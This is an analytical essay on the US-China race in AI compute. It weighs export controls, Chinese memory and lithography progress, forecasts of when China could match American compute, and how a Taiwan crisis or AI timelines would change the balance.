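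Anthropic replies that there is "little evidence" that China's efforts will challenge American and allied leadership, and that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls. Patel and colleagues measured the controls' effect more directly, estimating that if China had enough HBM for all the advanced dies it could make, Huawei could produce more than five million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. In trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, which suggests that the Chinese government also sees memory as the bottleneck.

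Some of the evidence on each side is weaker than it looks. CXMT's sales boom is due more to the worldwide memory shortage than to export controls. The estimate of five million chips assumes that SMIC would use all its advanced capacity for Ascend dies, leaving none for phone chips. SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work, favours strict controls.

Much of the disagreement about export controls comes from treating them as one policy. A ban on selling Nvidia chips sends customers to Huawei, but Huawei can't fill their orders if it is also barred from buying memory and chipmaking machines. Huawei already had more orders than it could fill, so extra customers could do little to raise its output in 2026, though their money could pay for factories that open later. Beijing would also protect Huawei's market without any American ban, since it keeps foreign AI chips out of state-funded data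 centres. The controls have probably reduced China's output of AI chips so far and increased its investment in replacing foreign suppliers. Whether that investment eventually makes up for the lost output depends largely on China's progress in lithography.

The controls also have gaps, which weakens the case for judging the policy by its results. Patel and colleagues point out that Japan and the Netherlands often match American rules six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese firms time to stockpile equipment. China can still buy some ASML machines that can be used to make 7 nm chips.

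### Chinese lithography machines

In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Shanghai Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that chipmakers were testing them. The Standard's *Inclusive governance takes center stage* gives planned output as five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) gives ASML's output as 130 a year.

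A month earlier, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* had predicted commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV only in the mid-2030s. That could still prove right, because five machines on trial are not commercial scale. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, nevertheless presents the July news as an embarrassment for the forecast. If output reaches 20 machines in 2027 and then doubles every year, it will pass ASML's current rate in 2030, and the predicted date will have been several years too late. The machines would also have to work reliably, and multipatterning for 7 nm chips requires much more precise alignment than printing 28 nm chips, which takes a single exposure per layer.

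EUV is much further away. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a Chinese prototype whose developers expect mass production to take three to five more years. ASML's production machines use sources of at least 250 watts. At the prototype's 15 watts, each exposure would take about 17 times as long, so an expensive machine would produce very few wafers. The light source is only one part of a machine with more than 100,000 components, for which ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* puts China about where ASML was in 2004. ASML's customers began mass production with EUV around 2019, so the same pace would take China to about 2041. China could go faster because it knows which approach works and can hire people with experience.

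Chinese announcements about lithography call for some caution. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that local governments and universities have political reasons to exaggerate, and that heavy state funding often leads to duplicated projects. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports the toolmaker SMEE's claim that it sources 90% of the parts in its machines locally. Even if the claim is accurate, the remaining 10% could include the lenses or lasers that are hardest to replace.

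### When China could supply itself

Forecasts of Chinese independence range from about 2030 to the late 2030s, partly because they mean different things by it.

| Forecast | What China would have | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, optimistic case | 12 to 18 million H100e a year from Huawei | 2030 | China uses 18 times as many wafers for HBM as in 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, earlier forecast | Significant numbers of domestic AI chips | Early 2030s | Weak enforcement of controls |
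| AI Futures Project, earlier forecast | The same | Late 2030s | Strict enforcement, including equipment and parts |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Commercial-scale immersion DUV machines | Mid-2030s | China develops them at about ASML's pace |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Commercial-scale EUV machines | Late 2030s | The same |

China could make large numbers of chips soonest with the foreign machines it already owns. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would produce about half to three-quarters as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia does in 2026. That would greatly increase China's supply, although Nvidia would have had four more years to grow. The scenario, which Epoch AI calls rough, assumes that SMIC can make enough dies to go with the available memory.

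This route depends on foreign parts and maintenance. Lithography machines need regular servicing, and Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to stop servicing DUV machines in China. If servicing continues and CXMT's expansion goes to plan, China could be making AI chips in large numbers by the early 2030s without having built a commercial EUV machine, though the chips would still be larger, slower and less efficient than the best foreign ones. If servicing stops, some of SMIC's existing capacity could gradually fail before Chinese-made machines are ready to replace it, which would delay large-scale production towards the later dates.

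## How forecasts of the US-China balance depend on timing

If China cannot make large numbers of AI chips until the 2030s, which country gains more from very capable AI could depend on when it arrives. AI that can do AI research without people might arrive in 2027 or 2028, while chips are still the main limit and the United States has far more of them. If it arrives in the mid-2030s, China may have its own chips as well as more electricity and more factories. In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summed this up as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins", where a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. ICLE's policy brief *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* treats timelines as central to the dispute over selling chips to China.

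### Why the date matters

Because chip plants take years to build, nearly all the chips available in 2028 will come from plants that already exist or are under construction. If AI takes over research that year, a country with more chips can run more AIs as researchers and more experiments, so it can make progress faster. If this happens in 2035 instead, China would have had time to build several generations of plants.

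In August 2026 Rhodium Group compared China with the G7 countries and their partners in eight layers of the AI economy. It found China dominant in raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. The G7 and its partners were dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital services, and slightly ahead in communications networks. The two sides were about level in AI models. China's strengths are mostly in things that take years to build and matter most once AI has to act on the physical world. Rhodium Group therefore wants Western governments to start from what they will need in the 2030s and plan backwards, and to pool their demand and production, since no single Western market can match China's scale.

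The date chosen for a forecast matters less if no single moment decides the US-China balance. In a December paper, Goujon and Reynolds of Rhodium Group ask whether full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people, would give the leader a lasting advantage or take effect gradually. If the advantage is lasting, the compute gap when self-improvement begins would matter far more than the gap five years later. Gradual effects would leave time for adoption and manufacturing to matter as well.

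Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gives an economic version of the argument. American companies are investing nearly $1 trillion in data centres this year. If that investment earns high returns, revenue will pay for more chips and the United States will pull further ahead, whether or not anyone builds AGI. If returns disappoint, American investment will slow while China finishes building its own complete chip supply chain. Early returns looked good in March, when Patel estimated that Anthropic had revenue of $20 billion a year from computing that would cost $13 billion to $14 billion a year to rent.

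China's leaders may be planning for slower AI progress. Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production, which would take it to around 2035. Until then, it accepts somewhat weaker models and tries to lead in applications. The strategy makes sense if AI develops gradually, but it would fail badly if 2027 and 2028 turned out to be decisive.

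### The 2025 forecast of a steady gap

In 2025, the AI Futures Project set out the case for an American advantage. It expected the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and forecast that these shares would stay about the same through 2027, even if China kept smuggling chips and made more of its own.

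Two other figures in the forecast imply that the compute gap would widen a little. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips, and sanctions made their compute about 60% more expensive. The United States already had five times as much compute as China, and at those rates it would have been adding about 6.4 times as much (4 × 1.6).

The gap has widened by more than that. Pilz and Khan's estimate for the end of 2026 is about 11 to 1 by location, roughly double the 2025 forecast. Some of the difference may come from how each group counted chips, but Dylan Patel also described a widening gap in an interview later in 2026. He said that in 2022 China was adding 30% to 35% of the world's new AI compute, measured by power, and the United States 45% to 50%. By the time of the interview, he said, China was adding less than 10% and the United States 70%. The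 AI Futures Project therefore overestimated China's relative position, which strengthens its conclusion about an early arrival.

The AI Futures Project conceded that China would be in a strong position in both chips and energy if the intelligence explosion did not come until the 2030s. It also thought enforcement of the export controls could decide how long the American lead lasted. A slight lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement were weak, while a strong lead could last until 2035 or beyond if it were strict.

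A newer, longer-range forecast, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, draws on forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. It projects that China's share of world AI compute will rise from 11% to 15% by 2031, while the United States will have a little under 70%, a ratio of about 4.6 to 1. The forecast measures compute in gigawatts, but Chinese chips do less work per watt, so China's current share is only about 5% in H100e. If its chips stayed as inefficient relative to everyone else's, the US lead in H100e would be about 11 to 1 in 2031, much the same as now.

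### Could China catch up by pooling its chips?

A country's total compute matters less for building the best model than the amount one project can use. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. It imagined that China would start to concentrate its chips in 2026 and put two-thirds of them, or 10% of the world's compute, into one national project. The leading American company would have 15% to 20%. Pooling would leave that company with only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, even though the United States would have five times as much as China.

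China now has less compute to pool. If it has 5% to 7% of the world's compute, a project that pooled two-thirds of that would have about 3% to 5%. OpenAI had about 10% at the end of 2025, so its share would be two to three times as large. The formula for expected lags used earlier would put a Chinese project with the same methods three to five months behind.

A Chinese national project could carry out a training run on the scale of Anthropic's Mythos model. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic pretrained Mythos on less than 200 megawatts of computing for about two months, although it had several gigawatts in total. The leading Chinese developers have only 100 to 200 megawatts each for all purposes, apart from ByteDance, which has much more. A national project would be much shorter of compute for the experiments that come before such a run, which Patel estimates take about half of a leading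 American developer's compute.

Pooling also has drawbacks. China's chips are spread over many sites and include several generations of Nvidia and Huawei products, which need different software. Companies would have to give up chips that serve their customers, and the country would have no more compute than before. Dylan Patel's figures for individual developers suggest that China had not pooled its chips on any large scale by late 2026. The United States could respond with a joint project, but it might take longer to organise because the government cannot easily order rival companies to cooperate.

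### Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030

Goujon and Reynolds compare two American policies. In the first, President Trump treats chips as something to bargain over with China. Chinese companies can keep renting American compute, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress strictly enforce the rules on remote access, stop smuggling, and withdraw the licences that let Nvidia sell H200s to China. For each policy, Rhodium Group estimates the gap if China's chip production grows slowly and if it grows quickly.

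| American policy | Growth of Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Slow | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Transactional | Fast | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | Slow | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | Fast | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The US-China balance in 2027 depends mostly on American policy, because Chinese factories cannot change much by then. By 2030 Chinese production matters more, and under strict enforcement it changes the gap from 17 times to 5 times. Enforcement is therefore most important to someone who expects decisive AI in 2027 or 2028, and how fast SMIC and CXMT can grow is most important to someone who expects it after 2030.

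Two of the scenarios end at 5 to 1, but China's access to compute would be more secure under strict enforcement, because most of its compute would be in Chinese chips that no foreign government could switch off. Under the transactional policy, China would rent part of its compute from American companies, which could cut off access in a crisis.

Goujon and Reynolds think the most likely outcome is a muddled mixture, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep changing. Meanwhile, China would continue to build its own industry. Since the November rule on remote access, policy has moved towards enforcement. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation and do not think Washington will return to its earlier approach. Two bills, RASA and MATCH, are pending.

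Dylan Patel expects Chinese production to rise sharply at the end of the decade. He thinks China will have at most 30 GW of AI compute in 2028, out of more than 200 GW worldwide, and will add only 5 to 10 GW of domestic chips that year. But for 2029 he called 50 GW of new compute in China "completely reasonable". Most of the chips would be Chinese, so the 50 GW would do only as much work as 20 GW of American chips. If his forecast of 90 to 100 GW of new compute worldwide includes China's 50, other countries would add 40 to 50 GW of better chips, or 2 to 2.5 times as much computing power as China.

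That forecast for 2029 is probably too high. Twenty gigawatts of American chips would equal about 20 million H100e even if they were no better than Nvidia's GB200. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes only 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. China could reach 50 GW only if it also imported large numbers of chips, which he allows for, or expanded its memory production much faster than Epoch AI expects.

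### When would China draw level?

A simple sum shows what a crossover depends on:

years to parity = ln(current ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth of Chinese compute ÷ yearly growth of US compute)

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States starts with eight times as much compute as China, and China's compute triples every year. China would catch up in about five years if American compute doubles every year, and in about 11 years if it grows 2.5-fold every year.

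| Yearly growth of US compute | China grows 2.5-fold | China grows 3-fold | China grows 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 2.5-fold | Never | 11 years | 4 years |
| 3-fold | Never | Never | 7 years |

Small changes in growth rates affect the time to parity much more than the starting ratio does. If Chinese compute grows 3-fold a year and American compute 2.5-fold, parity takes 10 years from a ratio of 6 to 1 and 13 years from 11 to 1. If American growth were 2.9-fold, parity would take 61 years.

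The longer catch-up times are not realistic forecasts, because no country can sustain such growth for long. If China's compute tripled every year for 11 years, it would grow more than 100,000-fold. A catch-up time of 11 years therefore means only that China would not catch up before growth rates changed.

Growth rates could change in China's favour if the United States reaches a limit first. World AI compute now grows about 2.2-fold a year, but Europe 2031 forecasts that this rate will fall to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because ASML cannot make EUV machines fast enough. A shortage of electricity could also slow American growth. If American compute grew only 1.25-fold a year while China's doubled, China would close a gap of 8 to 1 in a little over four years.

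The same formula can extend Rhodium Group's scenarios beyond 2030 if each country's growth continues at its 2027–2030 rate. Under the transactional policy, China would draw level around 2034 with fast growth in chip production and around 2044 with slow growth. Under strict enforcement, it would draw level around 2035 with fast growth and never with slow growth. Goujon and Reynolds make no such forecast, and nobody can predict chip production that far ahead, but these dates show how much the outcome depends on Chinese chip production. Dylan Patel declined to give a date for a crossover because the uncertainty by 2035 is so large. He expected that by 2030 China would be able to make DUV lithography machines entirely on its own, perhaps 100 a year, and would have working EUV machines but not yet be able to produce them in volume.

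### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic expects AI with transformational effects on the economy and society by 2028, so both of its scenarios assume a short timeline. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't get the capabilities that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the gaps remain open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than the United States does, and uses data centres full of older chips to sell cheap AI services to poorer countries.

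Anthropic's range for the US lead, 12 to 24 months, would require more than a compute advantage. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States 11 times as much compute as China. By the earlier formula, that implies a lead of about 11 months if methods spread freely. A 24-month lead would require a ratio of more than 140 to 1. American developers could reach the upper end of the range only by keeping their methods secret and preventing distillation, which is presumably why Anthropic asks for action on both chips and models.

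Anthropic doubts that clever methods will make up for China's shortage of chips, because finding those methods also takes compute. But it accepts that China could offset weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more widely abroad.

The scenarios leave out a third possibility, in which Washington tightens its controls but transformational AI arrives much later than 2028. China would then have more time and more reason to replace foreign suppliers.

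### Can the United States slow down and stay ahead?

Parrack argues that the United States has enough of a lead to run AI research below full speed for the sake of safety. Its models are only a few months ahead, but its lead in compute is worth several years of growth, and slowing research would not reduce its supply of chips. A US company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival could match the rival's research with 29% of its compute. If it used 57%, it would have twice the rival's research compute and, by Parrack's estimate of how compute affects speed, would progress about 1.4 times as fast. It could use the rest for safety, security and customers.

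Slowing down might not set developers back much. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026. A slower pace would also give developers time to protect their models from theft. If China can copy an American model, much of the American research lead could disappear almost immediately.

The length of the slowdown matters because the American compute advantage could shrink each year. If China's compute triples every year and America's grows 2.5-fold, a 9 to 1 advantage falls to 7.5 to 1 after one year and 5.2 to 1 after three. A slowdown of about a year would therefore leave most of the advantage in place, while one that lasted into the 2030s would depend on China's chip industry growing slowly. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed, if China pooled its compute and the United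 States could not, or if the United States lost its lead by accident.

Others want China to slow down too. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, the foreign policy scholar Hal Brands argues that the United States should not pause unless China shows restraint in return. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, warns that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it in second place permanently, and wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual agreement. Such a deal is harder to reach if the Chinese government expects to have plenty of chips by 2035, because it then has little reason to accept limits based on the balance in 2026, unless it also fears that decisive AI will arrive first.

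### Should China depend on American chips?

Supporters of tighter controls argue that every extra chip helps a Chinese developer train a better model or run more copies of it. Dwarkesh Patel put this to Jensen Huang of Nvidia in April 2026, using the example of AI that can find security flaws in software. Anthropic had given companies early access to its Mythos model so that they could fix such flaws before its general release. If a Chinese developer had built a similar model first, those companies would not have had that time. Patel accepted that China might eventually make more chips than anyone else, but thought the next few years were critical.

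Huang agreed that the United States should be first and have the most compute, but he objected to giving up the Chinese market. About half of the world's AI developers are in China, he said, and if they write their software for Huawei's chips, the models they release may run best on Huawei's chips everywhere. Other countries would then have a reason to buy Chinese hardware. He also argued that China already has enough compute to build dangerous models, because it can use its abundant electricity to run larger numbers of weaker chips.

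Huang's warning about software is plausible, because switching to another kind of chip takes a lot of work. But American developers already run their models on several kinds of chip, and selling phones and electric cars to China did not stop Chinese companies from taking over those markets. Huang replied that computing platforms are much harder to replace than cars. His argument about electricity is weaker, because Huawei is short of memory and working chips, and more power does not produce either. If China could easily make up the difference, its companies would also have less reason to buy from Nvidia.

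Export controls also have drawbacks. The American Action Forum notes that they raise American companies' expenses and can hand foreign markets to competitors, and that regulators struggle to track chips. The Asia Society reports a concern that broad restrictions speed up Chinese self-reliance and divide global research without measurably improving security. Supporters acknowledge that controls have drawbacks but think they are prudent because AI could change the military balance.

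Both sides have commercial interests. Huang told Fortune (2025) that Nvidia had lost its whole Chinese market, so looser rules could restore a great deal of revenue. TheZvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, treats his statements with caution for that reason. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers and for scarce chips. Chinese officials want other governments to believe that controls do not work, while Chinese technology companies want to buy more chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at one of these companies who called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow Chinese self-sufficiency. The dismissal undermines one of Huang's arguments, but a customer hoping for more chips has a reason to say it.

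Much of the dispute depends on whether strict controls make Chinese chip production grow faster. If they do, and a transactional policy would keep growth slow, Rhodium Group's projected gap for 2030 is 5 to 1 under either policy, and strict enforcement only gives the United States a larger lead in the years before. If Chinese production grows at the same speed under either policy, strict enforcement also leaves a larger gap in 2030: 17 to 1 instead of 5 to 1 with slow growth, or 5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1 with fast growth. Beijing was supporting its chipmakers long before the controls, so American chip sales would probably slow its efforts only a little.

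On a short timeline, the case for tight controls is strong, because the United States would have little time to benefit from Chinese dependence on American chips, while extra compute would help China at once. On a long timeline, that dependence could be worth more, but only if it lasted and the United States was willing to use it as leverage. Renting chips gives the United States more leverage than selling them, because a cloud company can close an account in a day, but nobody can recall a chip already in China. Controls on chipmaking machines work more slowly than controls on chips, but they matter more after 2030. A government unsure about timelines could therefore let Chinese companies rent some compute under supervision while strictly limiting the machines and memory China needs to make its own chips.

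### What a Taiwan crisis would do to the forecasts

All of these forecasts of an American advantage depend on chips that TSMC makes and packages in Taiwan. The AI Futures Project treats TSMC as part of the American sphere of influence and does not consider what would happen if China invaded or blockaded the island.

A crisis would not affect the chips American companies already have, but those companies rely on their compute growing very fast. When compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of the stock at the end of each year was added during that year. If deliveries stopped for a year, the United States would end that year with 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had.

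China would lose supplies too. Many of its best chips are Nvidia products made by TSMC, and the companies that service its foreign lithography machines would probably leave. But its own factories could keep running for a while. Suppose American compute stayed at about 46 million H100e from the end of 2026, when China had 4 million and its factories were making 1.1 million a year. If their output doubled every year, China would pass the United States in 2031. If it tripled every year, China would catch up by the end of 2029. These dates are probably too early, because the 1.1 million includes chips with foreign memory, and TSMC's plants in Arizona might keep working.

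The timing of a crisis over Taiwan matters as much as the timing of AI. If AI took over research in 2027 and a war began in 2029, the United States might already have gained most of the benefit of its larger stock of chips. If the war came first, the United States could lose the growth its advantage depends on. Export controls could also make a crisis slightly more likely, because China has less to lose from a shutdown of Taiwan's factories if it cannot buy their best chips.
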